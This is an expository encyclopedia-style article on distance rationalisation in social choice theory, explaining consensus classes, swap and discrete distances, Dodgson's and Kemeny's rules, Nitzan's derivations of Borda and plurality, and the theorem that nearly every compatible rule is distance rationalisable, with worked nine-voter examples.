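# Distance rationalisation of voting rules

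## Profiles, indisputable winners and the nearest one: the basic idea

Distance rationalisation is a way of explaining voting rules in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. It describes a voting rule by two choices. The first is a set of elections whose winner nobody could reasonably dispute, such as those in which every voter has the same favourite. The second is a measure of how far apart two elections are. The winner of any other election is whoever wins the nearest election in that set. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, built a voting rule this way in 1876, and economists and computer scientists have worked out the general theory since the early 1980s.

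Voting rules need explaining because sensible ones can give different winners for the same votes, even in very small elections. Suppose nine voters rank three candidates, a, b and c, as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 2 | b | c | a |

Under plurality, the candidate with the most first places wins. Here a wins with four, against three for c and two for b. Under the Borda rule, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below her on a ballot, so with three candidates a first place is worth two points and a second place one. Now b wins with 11 points, and a and c have 8 each. Single transferable vote (STV) repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places until only one is left. Here b is eliminated first. The two voters who ranked b first now have c on top, and c beats a by five to four.

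Brandt, Conitzer and Endriss (2012), in *Computational Social Choice*, present the same election as a story about lunch, adapted from the mathematician Donald Saari. Four Dutchmen, three Germans and two Frenchmen must agree on a single drink. From the same ballots, plurality picks milk (a) and STV picks beer (c), although wine (b) would beat beer by six votes to three and milk by five to four head to head.

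### Elections with an indisputable winner

The full list of the voters' rankings is a profile, with one ranking, or ballot, per voter. A voting rule takes a profile and returns a winner, or several winners if there is a tie. Some profiles look as if they need no rule at all, since anyone can see who should win. A consensus class is a set of such profiles, together with the name of the winner for each of them. Most of the literature works with four:

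- Strong unanimity (S): every voter submits the same ranking, and the candidate at the top of it wins.
- Unanimity (U): every voter ranks the same candidate first, though they may disagree about the rest.
- Majority consensus (M): more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first.
- Condorcet consensus (C): some candidate, the Condorcet winner, beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote.

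Each class contains the one before it. Voters with identical rankings have the same favourite. If all voters share a favourite, then more than half do, and a candidate whom more than half rank first wins every head-to-head vote. Other classes can be added. Elkind and Slinko's *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* mentions a stricter version of M with a two-thirds threshold, modelled on countries where two thirds of eligible voters must support a change to the constitution.

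Winners are harder to call indisputable in wider classes. In *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko describe the Condorcet class as somewhat more controversial than the two kinds of unanimity, and the nine-voter election shows why. It is not in S or U, and it just misses M because a has four first places and would need five. But it is in C because b beats both a and c. Anyone who accepts C as the standard of agreement must therefore say that b has already won, which supporters of plurality and of STV would deny.

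A rule is called "compatible" with a consensus class if it elects only the consensus winner in every profile of the class. These nine ballots show that neither plurality nor STV is compatible with C.

### How far apart two elections are

The other ingredient is a distance. Mathematicians use the word for any function d that gives a number to each pair of items and obeys four axioms, for all items x, y and z:

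1. d(x, y) ≥ 0: no distance is negative.
2. d(x, y) = 0 exactly when x and y are the same item.
3. d(x, y) = d(y, x): the way back is as long as the way there.
4. d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z): a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This is the triangle inequality.

These requirements are weak, but they exclude some natural measures of distance. Elkind and Slinko point out that the number of ballots one has to add to turn one profile into another violates the symmetry axiom, because adding more ballots never undoes an addition. Counting both added and deleted ballots restores symmetry.

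A pseudodistance is a function that satisfies the first, third and fourth axioms but can assign distance zero to two different items. One example assigns 0 to two ballots with the same favourite and 1 to two ballots with different favourites, so a>b>c and a>c>b are at distance zero.

Two distances between rankings come up often. The swap distance is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings order differently. Between a>b>c and b>c>a it is 2, because the rankings disagree about a and b and about a and c, but both put b ahead of c. It is also the smallest number of exchanges of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other, hence the name. In this example, a moves down past b, then past c. The swap distance is also called the Kendall tau distance or Kemeny distance. The much cruder discrete distance is 0 if two rankings are identical and 1 otherwise, so a>b>c is as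 far from a>c>b as from its complete reversal, c>b>a, although the swap distances are 1 and 3. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, suggests reading the discrete distance as the cost of changing a ballot, which is 1 however large the change.

To get from rankings to whole profiles, the simplest method is to compare the two profiles voter by voter and add up the results:

D(R, R′) = d(u₁, v₁) + d(u₂, v₂) + … + d(uₙ, vₙ),

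where uᵢ is voter i's ballot in profile R and vᵢ is the same voter's ballot in R′. With the discrete distance, the sum is the number of voters whose ballots differ, also known as the Hamming distance. With the swap distance, it is the total number of swaps across all ballots. Both profiles must have the same candidates and the same voters. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026), in *How Similar Are Two Elections?*, offer a helpful picture for this: one electorate at two different points in time.

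### The definition

With a consensus class K and a distance D in hand, the definition is short. It appears in this form in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko. The score of a candidate x in a profile R is the distance from R to the nearest profile in K that x wins:

score(x) = the minimum of D(R, R′) over all profiles R′ in K whose consensus winner is x.

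The candidates with the lowest score are the winners. A voting rule is distance rationalisable by K and D if it selects exactly these winners in every possible profile. The definition requires agreement in every profile because two quite different rules can easily agree on one election.

Every possible profile can be pictured as a point on a map. A few points are labelled with a candidate's name, and each unlabelled point takes the name on the closest label. If several labels are equally close, the candidates they name tie.

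By the second axiom, a profile is at distance zero only from itself. If a profile already belongs to K, its consensus winner therefore scores 0 and every other candidate scores more. So with the class C, b wins the nine-voter election under any distance.

### One class, two distances

Now take the class U and the discrete distance, and start with candidate a. The profiles in U that a wins are those in which all nine voters have a on top. Each voter can do that in two ways, a>b>c or a>c>b, which makes 2⁹ = 512 profiles. There is no need to search through them, because the distance is a sum and each voter contributes separately. Four voters already have a first, and leaving their ballots alone costs nothing. The other five must change, at a cost of one each. So the score of a is 5. (In fact 32 of the 512 profiles are equally near, since each of the five can order b and c either way, but only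 the distance counts.)

Candidate b has two first places, so seven ballots must change and her score is 7. Candidate c has three, so her score is 6. Candidate a has the lowest score, 5, so she wins, as she does under plurality.

If we keep U but measure with the swap distance, the number of changes needed to put a candidate on top of a ballot now depends on how far down she starts. She needs one swap from second place and two from third.

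| Ballot | Voters | Swaps to put a first | Swaps to put b first | Swaps to put c first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| c>b>a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b>c>a | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for all nine voters | | 10 | 7 | 10 |

The total for a is 4×0 + 3×2 + 2×2 = 10. For b it is 4×1 + 3×1 + 2×0 = 7, and for c it is 4×2 + 3×0 + 2×1 = 10. So b wins, as she does under the Borda rule. Both matches hold for any profile, because each first place a candidate gains lowers her discrete score by one, and each Borda point lowers her swap score by one.

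Both calculations define agreement as every voter having the same favourite. They differ in how they treat the seven voters who do not rank b first, all of whom rank her second. If every change to a ballot counts the same, being ranked second gives b no advantage, and she is the hardest candidate to unite behind. If it matters how far a voter has to move, those second places make her the easiest.

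### Where rules part ways

We can also keep the swap distance and change the definition of agreement from U to M, so that a candidate needs only five of the nine first places. Candidate a is one short, and getting the fifth takes at least two swaps, which move her from the bottom of a ballot to the top. Candidate c is two short and also needs two swaps, one on each of the two b>c>a ballots. Candidate b is three short and needs three swaps. So a and c tie, and b, the clear winner under U, comes last.

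This suggests a general way to read disputes over voting rules, which Elkind and colleagues adopt. On this reading, rules differ in the kind of consensus they look for and in how they measure closeness to it. Someone who prefers Borda to plurality may want the same kind of agreement as a plurality supporter and disagree only about what counts as close to it. This reading is attractive, but the nine-voter election already gives two reasons for caution.

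More than one pair can produce the same rule. Under M with the discrete distance, a must gain one ballot, c two and b three, so a wins again. Elkind and colleagues note that this pair reproduces plurality in every profile, as does U with the discrete distance. Two people could therefore hold different views of what agreement is and still never disagree about a winner. STV elects c in this election, but c is never the sole winner when U, M or C is combined with either the swap or the discrete distance. If STV has a rationale of this kind, it must use a less obvious consensus class or distance.

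### What it means to rationalise a rule

To "rationalise" a rule in this literature is to give a rationale for it, not to make excuses for a bad rule after the fact, though the rationale may still be a poor one. Economists also use the word more narrowly, for explaining a person's or a group's choices as the product of a consistent preference ordering, and Elkind and Slinko distinguish the two senses. In distance rationalisation, one can start from a familiar rule and look for a class and a distance that produce it, or start from a class and a distance, such as M and the swap distance, and see what rule results.

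There are two better-known ways to defend a voting rule. The axiomatic approach lists properties that a good rule should have and looks for rules that have them all. This works well with two candidates and an odd number of voters. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority voting is then the only rule that always names a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and never turns a winner into a loser because a voter moved her up. With three or more candidates, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 limits this approach. If a method turns ballots into a collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences between any two candidates, and ranks those two without regard to where voters place the others, then one voter dictates the result. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* that even when the chosen axioms are compatible,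 many rules may satisfy them, which leaves the final choice somewhat arbitrary.

The other defence, based on probability, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 treated votes as error-prone judgements about which candidate is really best. On this view, the right rule is the one most likely to identify that candidate.

The search for the nearest consensus does not assume that there is a correct answer. In lecture slides on the distance approach from *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, Pacuit (2012) quotes the economist H. Peyton Young, who thought that when people differ in their values and nobody has made an error, it is better to see group choice as "an exercise in finding a compromise between conflicting opinions".

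## Dodgson, Kemeny and Nitzan: the first rules built on closeness, 1876–1981

Long before there was a general theory of the compromises Young describes, Charles Dodgson in 1876 and the American mathematician John Kemeny in 1959 each proposed a new voting rule that elects whoever is closest to an agreed result. From 1979 the economist Shmuel Nitzan used the same idea to explain existing rules, including Borda and plurality.

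### Dodgson's swaps

One of Dodgson's pamphlets on voting, from 1876, dealt with a problem that Condorcet had found in the previous century: majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose four voters rank a>b>c, three rank b>c>a and two rank c>a>b. Then a beats b by six votes to three, b beats c by seven to two, and c beats a by five to four. Every candidate loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

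A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates, counted over all the ballots, that would make her the Condorcet winner. In such a case, the candidate with the lowest score wins. In the circular election, a already beats b and needs one more vote against c. Swapping c and a on one b>c>a ballot gives her that vote, so her score is 1. Candidate b needs two more votes against a, which takes two swaps on a>b>c ballots. Candidate c needs three more against b, which takes three swaps, so a wins.

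In the nine-voter election from the previous section, b is the Condorcet winner, so her score is 0. Candidate a loses to both b and c by four votes to five, so she needs one more vote against each. Each swap lifts her past only one rival, so she needs at least two. Two are enough, because they can take her from the bottom of a c>b>a ballot to the top, so her score is 2. Candidate c already beats a, but only three voters rank her above b and she needs five. Swapping b and c on the two b>c>a ballots gives her the other two votes, so her score is also 2.

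In distance rationalisation, Dodgson's rule combines the Condorcet class C with the swap distance. Elkind and colleagues treat this as hardly more than a restatement of the rule, because a candidate's Dodgson score is the swap distance to the nearest profile in C that the candidate wins. It follows that Dodgson's rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

Counting swaps is less natural than it looks, because a candidate's score depends partly on who happens to be ranked between her and the favourite. To overtake the favourite on a ballot, she has to pass everyone in between, and each of them adds a swap, even rivals she already beats by a wide margin.

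### Kemeny's consensus ranking

Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, describe Kemeny's problem as finding a consensus ranking for a group of experts who have each ranked the same alternatives. He planned to turn this into a problem "analogous to those of classical statistics". A median of a set of numbers is a number with the smallest total distance to all of them. A median ranking would have the smallest total distance to the experts' rankings, but finding it requires a way to measure the distance between two rankings.

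Kemeny wrote down conditions that a sensible distance between rankings should meet and proved that only one distance meets them all. Some are the usual geometric ones, such as the triangle inequality. The most distinctive concerns rankings that lie between two others. The ranking b>a>c lies between a>b>c and b>c>a, because on every pair of candidates it agrees with at least one of the two. Kemeny required distances to add up in such cases, so the distance from a>b>c to b>c>a equals the distance from a>b>c to b>a>c plus the distance from b>a>c to b>c>a. He added a kind of independence condition, which makes the identical parts of two rankings irrelevant to the distance between them, and a condition that fixes the unit of measurement.

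The resulting distance is twice the swap distance. Can (2015), in *Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules*, notes that Kemeny counted each swap as 2, while later authors count 1. Kemeny also allowed experts to rank alternatives as equal, so changing a>b to b>a takes two steps, with a tie in between.

These conditions give the swap distance a justification that Dodgson's rule lacked, but they also favour some voting rules over others. The discrete distance violates the betweenness condition because it puts a>b>c and b>c>a at distance 1, while the distances from a>b>c to b>a>c and from b>a>c to b>c>a add up to 2. Accepting Kemeny's conditions therefore means rejecting the distance that, together with unanimity, leads to plurality.

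To find the Kemeny ranking of the nine-voter election, we can count, for each pair of candidates, the voters who disagree with each possible order. Five voters prefer b to a, so ranking a above b adds 5 disagreements and ranking b above a adds 4. The same numbers hold with c in place of b. Ranking b above c adds 3 disagreements, and ranking c above b adds 6.

| Collective ranking | Disagreements about a and b | About a and c | About b and c | Total |
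|---|---|---|---|---|
| b>c>a | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| b>a>c | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| a>b>c | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| c>b>a | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| c>a>b | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| a>c>b | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The ranking b>c>a has the lowest total, 11. As a voting rule, Kemeny's method elects the top candidate in the best ranking, which here is b. The plurality winner, a, comes last in that ranking.

This rule uses strong unanimity, S, as its consensus class. Turning the nine ballots into nine copies of b>c>a takes 11 swaps, and no other ranking takes fewer. The closest ranking with a on top takes 13 swaps and the closest with c on top takes 14, so a, b and c score 13, 11 and 14.

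Although S is the narrowest of the four classes, Kemeny's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. If a ranking does not put the Condorcet winner on top, swapping her with the candidate directly above her changes the order of only that pair, and more voters agree with the new order than with the old one. The swap therefore reduces the total distance, so the original ranking cannot have been the best.

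Young and Levenglick used the same reasoning in an axiomatic defence of the rule. They required a method to treat all alternatives alike. If a majority prefers x to y, no collective ranking should put y immediately above x. And if two committees separately arrive at the same ranking, they should also arrive at it when they meet together, a property they call consistency. They proved that Kemeny's method is essentially the only one with all three properties. Young later gave the rule another justification, as the best estimate of a true ranking from error-prone votes.

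This theorem is strong evidence for the rule when the outcome is a full ranking, but weaker evidence when only the winner matters. If two committees agree on their first choice but disagree about the rest, consistency for rankings places no constraint on what they choose together. One could instead require the combined committee to keep the shared first choice, but Young and Levenglick showed that, with three or more alternatives, no method that always elects the Condorcet winner can meet this requirement.

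Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules use the same distance, and both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When there is none, the Dodgson winner can occupy any position in the Kemeny ranking, even the last, according to a 2001 result by Ratliff that the political scientist Hannu Nurmi listed among the known results in 2004. The two rationales differ only in their consensus class, so the disagreement must come from there.

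### Why the winner can be hard to find

Finding the winner under either rule can take an enormous amount of computation. Kemeny's method compares six rankings when there are three candidates, 3,628,800 when there are ten, and about 2.4 billion billion when there are twenty. For many other problems, a clever method avoids checking every possibility, but there is good reason to think that no method does so here in every case.

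Elkind and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick that finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved the same for Kemeny's rule. A fast method that always solves an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems in scheduling, logistics, logic and elsewhere, for which researchers have found none in decades of searching. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

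In 1997 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe showed that finding the winner under Dodgson's rule is among the hardest problems in a class that probably extends beyond NP. A computer could solve the problems in this class quickly if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers immediately. The extra difficulty arises because naming a winner involves comparing the exact scores of all candidates. One must find a small set of swaps for one candidate and also be sure that no other candidate needs fewer. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved the same result for Kemeny's rule in 2005.

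Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules are hard to compute for different reasons. Under Dodgson's rule, a candidate can be moved up a different number of places on each ballot, and each place gains her a vote against one particular rival. She needs a certain number of extra votes against each rival, and the task is to find the combination of moves that meets all these needs with the fewest places in total. If there are only a few voters, one can try every combination. Under Kemeny's rule, the voters must end up with a common ranking, and the difficulty is the number of possible rankings. Having few voters does not help much, since Cynthia Dwork and colleagues found in 2001 that the problem is NP-hard even with four ballots.

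These results concern the worst case as the numbers grow, and a committee choosing between five applicants can find either winner by brute force. The objection is more serious for public elections with long lists of candidates, where voters might reasonably expect to be able to check the result. The Borda rule avoids both problems, even though its score also counts swaps, because under U we can handle each ballot separately.

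### How Borda and plurality follow from unanimity

Work based on that observation turned distance rationalisation from inventing voting rules to explaining them. Farkas and Nitzan (1979), in *The Borda Rule and Pareto Stability*, a two-page comment in *Econometrica*, linked the Borda rule to the Pareto criterion, under which a candidate should not win if every voter prefers the same other candidate. Marchant (2001), in a further comment of the same title, summarises their principle as electing the candidate whom all voters agree should win or, if they disagree, the candidates closest to unanimity. Farkas and Nitzan showed that this gives exactly the Borda winners.

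Two years later, Nitzan's *Some measures of closeness to unanimity and their implications* (1981) applied the same principle with four different functions for the distance between profiles and showed that each leads to a particular rule. Two of the rules are Borda and plurality.

The nine-voter election illustrated both, and a general proof is short. Let there be n voters and m candidates, and let N₁(x) be the number of voters who rank candidate x first, N₂(x) the number who rank x second, and so on down to Nₘ(x). The consensus class is U, so the task is to put x at the top of every ballot while changing the ballots as little as possible.

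With the discrete distance, a ballot that already has x on top costs nothing and every other ballot costs 1. The score of x is therefore

score(x) = n − N₁(x).

The number of voters is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the most first places, the plurality winner, has the lowest score. In his lecture slides, Pacuit uses the pseudodistance that compares only the voters' favourites. This gives the same scores, because in both versions the amount a ballot adds to x's score depends only on whether the ballot ranks x first.

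With the swap distance, suppose that a voter ranks x in position k. Then k−1 candidates stand above her. One swap can take her past only one of them, so the ballot needs at least k−1 swaps. Moving x up one place at a time takes exactly k−1, so that is the cost. Adding up all the ballots gives

score(x) = 0·N₁(x) + 1·N₂(x) + … + (m−1)·Nₘ(x).

In the same notation, the Borda score of x is

Borda(x) = (m−1)·N₁(x) + (m−2)·N₂(x) + … + 0·Nₘ(x).

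On each ballot, the swaps and points for x add up to m−1, wherever x is ranked. Over all n ballots they add up to n(m−1), which is the same for every candidate, so the candidate who needs the fewest swaps has the most Borda points. In the nine-voter election the total is 9×2 = 18. Candidate b needs 7 swaps and has 11 points, while a and c each need 10 swaps and have 8 points.

The swap score can be read as a count of objections to x, one for each rival that each voter prefers to x. If there are none, every voter ranks x first, and the Pareto criterion alone excludes everyone else. The Borda winner is the candidate with the fewest objections, and so the closest to being every voter's first choice.

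Pacuit illustrates the calculation with 21 voters and four candidates. Three voters rank A>B>C>D, five rank A>C>B>D, seven rank B>D>C>A and six rank C>B>D>A. The same ballots are a good test of all the rules discussed so far, because each change to the rationale alters the result.

| Consensus class and distance | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of D | Winner | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
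| U, discrete | 13 | 14 | 15 | 21 | A | Plurality |
| U, swap | 39 | 19 | 25 | 43 | B | Borda |
| S, swap | 56 | 42 | 41 | 69 | C | Kemeny |
| C, swap | 9 | 1 | 0 | 15 | C | Dodgson |

Candidate A has the most first places, eight, but the other 13 voters all rank her last. The discrete distance does not take this into account, while the swap distance counts three swaps for each of those 13 ballots. Switching from the discrete distance to the swap distance therefore changes the winner from A to B. (Pacuit's slide gives D a Borda score of 42 instead of 43, an addition error that does not affect the winner.)

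The winner changes from B to C between the second and third rows only because the consensus class changes. To make everyone submit the same ranking with x on top, one first has to bring x to the top of every ballot, which takes exactly as many swaps as her score under U. The voters must then also agree on the order of the remaining candidates, which takes 23 more swaps for B and 16 for C. Kemeny's rule counts these extra swaps, and Borda's does not. C needs fewer of them because all 21 voters prefer B to D, so less disagreement remains once C is on top.

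If a club is electing a president, disagreement about who would have come third seems irrelevant, which favours U over S. The case for S is stronger if the club needs a full order of preference, for example because its first choice may decline.

Both derivations also choose to minimise the sum of the voters' compromises, regardless of how those compromises are shared. Can describes Nitzan's procedure as minimising total compromise "from a utilitarian perspective". In the nine-voter election, uniting behind b takes seven swaps, one each by seven voters, while uniting behind a takes ten, two each by five voters. Here the option with fewer swaps also spreads them more evenly, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

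### Why unanimity?

Nitzan cites an older tradition in economics that favours unanimity. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a parliament should approve public spending, together with the taxes that pay for it, only by a nearly unanimous vote. If everybody agrees, nobody has to pay for a project that is worth less to them than it costs them. Nitzan also cites *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat unanimity as the standard for collective decisions and explain less demanding rules by the time and effort that full agreement would take.

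A voting rule is a short step from there, but unanimity has a different role in it. Wicksell requires unanimity, so a few opponents can block a proposal and keep things as they are. An election has to produce a winner, and Nitzan's procedure measures distance from unanimity without giving any voter a veto. The tradition therefore explains why someone might take unanimity as the ideal, but Nitzan's procedure lacks the protection for minorities that made unanimity attractive to Wicksell.

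Nitzan later gave a more explicit reason. Nitzan (2009), in *Rule selection based on compromise with the unanimity criterion*, a chapter of his book *Collective Preference and Choice*, starts from a weakness of the axiomatic approach noted earlier: when people agree on only a few desirable properties, many rules may have them all. He calls this "excessive success". Almost everyone accepts unanimity, for example, but it leaves most elections undecided. He proposes using it as the benchmark and choosing the rule that makes the best compromise with it. Nitzan (2010), in *Demystifying the ‘metric approach to social compromise with the unanimity criterion’*, adds support from Donald Saari, who blames the impossibility theorems on conditions that force a method to look at each pair of candidates in isolation, which throws away the information that each voter has a coherent ranking.

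Even unanimity is a less clear benchmark when ballots are not strict rankings. Marchant tried to extend Farkas and Nitzan's result to ballots with ties and several other kinds of preference, and found that it was no longer clear how to define an obvious winner. For example, if voters may rank candidates as equal, two candidates can share the top place on every ballot.

The other two rules in Nitzan's 1981 paper have attracted much less attention, and neither appears in the catalogue of rationalisations that Elkind and colleagues compiled. One is the probabilistic Borda rule, a term that usually means a lottery in which each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to her Borda score. In the nine-voter election, b would win with probability 11/27 (about 41%), and a and c with probability 8/27 each (about 30%). Nitzan cites a 1973 paper by Michael Intriligator, which Felix Brandt counts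 among the first formal studies of voting rules whose outcome is a lottery. *Social preference ordering in a probabilistic voting model* (1975) sets out a related model, in which society averages the probabilities that individuals assign to the alternatives and then uses those averages to draw an alternative at random. If each voter's probabilities are proportional to the Borda points on her ballot, this procedure is the probabilistic Borda rule.

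The other is the "L-procedure". The L may stand for "lexicographic", in which case the rule would compare outcomes first by how the worst-off voters fare. Nitzan cites Peter Hammond's 1976 paper on John Rawls's difference principle, which ranks social arrangements by how well the worst-off do. Such a measure would take account of who bears the burden of compromise, which the sum of swaps leaves out.

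Four measures produced four rules from a single idea of agreement. This weakens Nitzan's 2009 argument, because we still have to choose, only now among distances instead of rules. That can still be progress, since it is easier to argue about whether a second place should count for more than a last place than to argue about two whole rules. But the benchmark does not determine which distance to use, and Kemeny's conditions do so only for people who accept them.

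## The theorem that almost every rule fits, 1985–1989

Nitzan's 1981 paper connected four rules to unanimity and left open how many others have a rationale of this kind. Within five years, two papers showed that nearly all do. Lerer and Nitzan (1985), in *Some general results on the metric rationalization for social decision rules*, used a variant of the Pareto criterion to identify the rules that a distance can rationalise. Campbell and Nitzan (1986), in *Social compromise and social metrics*, generalised the result. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, unaware of either paper, rediscovered the result in 2010, which prompted them to restrict which distances count.

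For a fixed set of candidates and a fixed number of voters, the theorem applies to any voting rule under which every candidate wins alone in at least one profile, and any consensus class K in which every candidate is the consensus winner of at least one profile. Some distance rationalises the rule with K if and only if the rule is compatible with K, meaning that it elects only the consensus winner in every profile of K.

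Compatibility is a weak requirement. If K is U, the rule only has to elect a candidate whom every voter ranks first, when there is one, and any rule that satisfies the Pareto criterion does so.

### The proof

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If K and some distance rationalise a rule, the rule must elect only the consensus winner at each consensus profile. Such a profile is at distance 0 only from itself, so no other candidate scores 0.

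For the other direction, given a compatible rule, we need a distance that rationalises it. Two different profiles are at distance 1 if one is a consensus profile and the rule elects its consensus winner in the other, alone or in a tie. Otherwise they are at distance 2. This function is never negative, is zero only for identical profiles and is symmetric. It also obeys the triangle inequality, because the two distances through a third profile add up to at least 2, and no distance exceeds 2.

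Take a profile P outside K. If the rule elects x in P, then K contains a profile that x wins, and that profile is at distance 1 from P. No profile in K is closer, since only P is at distance 0 from P, so x scores 1. If the rule does not elect y in P, every profile in K that y wins is at distance 2, so y scores 2. So the candidates with the lowest score are exactly the rule's winners.

If P is in K, its consensus winner has the lowest score. By compatibility, the rule also elects only that candidate, so it gives the same winners as K and this distance in every profile.

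Campbell and Nitzan's own distance is slightly different, as Hadjibeyli and Wilson (2016) explain in *Distance Rationalization of Social Rules*. Two different profiles are at distance 1 if the rule elects a single winner in one and that candidate is among the winners in the other, and at distance 2 otherwise. This definition does not depend on K, so the same distance works for every class compatible with the rule.

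### What the theorem excludes

Hadjibeyli and Wilson also identified the exceptions. If we can choose both the class and the distance, the only rules without a rationale are those under which some candidate can share a win but never win alone. Veto, under which the candidates with the fewest last places win, can be such a rule. A committee of three choosing among five applicants can put at most three of them last, so at least two always tie for the win, and no class and distance rationalise veto for that committee.

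The theorem excludes more rules if we fix the class in advance. The table shows which familiar rules are compatible with each of the four standard classes, for three or more candidates and any reasonably large number of voters.

| Rule | S | U | M | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dodgson | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plurality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| STV | yes | yes | yes | no |
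| Borda | yes | yes | no | no |
| Veto | no | no | no | no |

Borda is not compatible with M because a majority's favourite can lose. If five voters rank a>b>c and four rank b>c>a, then b beats a by 13 points to 10. Veto is not compatible even with S. If every voter submits a>b>c, nobody ranks a or b last, so they tie.

Each "no" rules out every distance. For example, no distance makes Borda the rule that elects the Condorcet winner of the nearest profile that has one.

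### A distance written from the answer

The theorem makes it much less informative to learn that a rule is distance rationalisable. STV is compatible with U, so some distance rationalises it, although the swap and discrete distances do not. Under the distance used in the proof, the nine-voter election is at distance 1 from the 512 unanimous profiles that c wins and at distance 2 from the 1,024 that a or b wins.

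One of those 512 is the profile in which all nine voters submit c>a>b. None of them cast that ballot, so all nine would have to change theirs. Only five would have to change their ballots to make a the unanimous winner, yet every profile that a wins unanimously is twice as far away. These distances reflect only that STV elects c, not how much the ballots change, and we have to run STV before we can compute them.

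The theorem also applies to absurd rules. One such rule elects the unanimous favourite if there is one, and otherwise the candidate with the fewest first places. With candidates a, b and c, if eight of nine voters rank a first and the ninth ranks b first, this rule elects c. It is compatible with U, so there is a distance under which c is the candidate closest to unanimous support.

The theorem requires very little of a rule. Nine voters and three candidates allow 6⁹ = 10,077,696 profiles, and compatibility fixes the winner only in the 1,536 that are in U. In each of the others, a rule can return any of the seven non-empty sets of candidates. That leaves 7 to the power of 10,076,160 rules, and all of them are distance rationalisable with U.

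If we may also choose the consensus class, even veto can be distance rationalised in most electorates, for example by using the class of all profiles in which veto elects a single winner. Elkind and colleagues call such rationalisations "very unnatural" and conclude that we learn nothing about a rule's properties from knowing only that it is distance rationalisable.

If we keep a rule's distance but add to the consensus class K every profile in which the rule already elects a single winner, the rule can change. Hadjibeyli and Wilson constructed an example of this. A simpler one has five profiles along a road, at kilometres 0, 4, 5, 5.5 and 10. Only the two at the ends are in K, with a as the winner at 0 and b at 10. The rule therefore elects a at 4 and b at 5.5, and the two tie at 5. If we add the profiles at 4 and 5.5 to K, the profile at 5 is one kilometre from a win for a and half a kilometre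 from a win for b, so b now wins there alone.

A useful rationale therefore needs a class and a distance that someone could defend without knowing who wins.

### Which rules come from treating candidates alike

The 1985 paper also contains a result with real content. It keeps U as the consensus class and restricts the distance, and it arrives at the scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position on a ballot. In the version that Elkind and colleagues published in 2015, the distance between profiles is the sum of the voters' changes of ranking, and the distance d between two rankings meets two conditions:

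- Neutrality: if we rename the candidates in the same way in both rankings, the distance between them stays the same.
- Rank monotonicity: on any ballot, bringing a lower-placed candidate to the top never costs less than bringing a higher-placed one there.

A rule is rationalisable by U and a pseudodistance of this kind if and only if it is a scoring rule whose points never increase from one position to the next.

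The proof starts from the distance β_k between a ballot that ranks x in position k and the nearest ranking with x on top. By neutrality, β_k depends only on k. If ballot v has x in position k and ballot w has y there, renaming each candidate in v as the candidate in the same position in w turns v into w and x into y. The renaming also turns the rankings with x on top into the rankings with y on top and preserves all distances, so the shortest distance is the same for both ballots.

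A ballot that already has x on top needs no change, so β₁ = 0. By rank monotonicity, β₁ ≤ β₂ ≤ … ≤ βₘ, where m is the number of candidates. Now let position k be worth

α_k = βₘ − β_k

points. Last place is worth nothing, and no position is worth less than the one below it. Under U we can handle each ballot separately, so the distance from the whole profile to unanimity behind x is the sum of the costs. With n voters, this gives

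score(x) = n·βₘ − (total points of x).

The first term is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the most points is closest to unanimity. This generalises the argument that linked the swap distance to Borda.

Conversely, given points α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ, we can define the distance between two rankings as the sum, over all candidates, of the absolute difference between the points a candidate gets from each. If x moves from position k to the top, she gains α₁ − α_k points. Every ballot gives the same total number of points, so the other candidates together lose as much as she gains, and the distance is at least 2(α₁ − α_k). Swapping x with the top candidate achieves this minimum. The minimum total distance needed to put a candidate first on every ballot is therefore a constant minus twice her points, so the candidate with the most points wins.

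For three candidates, the costs and the resulting points are as follows.

| Distance between rankings | Cost from 1st, 2nd and 3rd place | Points | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Plurality |
| Swap | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 | Borda |
| Spearman's footrule (total number of places that candidates move) | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 2, 0 | Borda |
| Sertel's distance (last position at which the rankings differ) | 0, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 0 | Borda with an extra point for first place |

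Two distances can therefore differ on many pairs of rankings and still produce the same rule. The rule depends only on the relative sizes of the distances from each ranking to the nearest ranking that puts a given candidate first.

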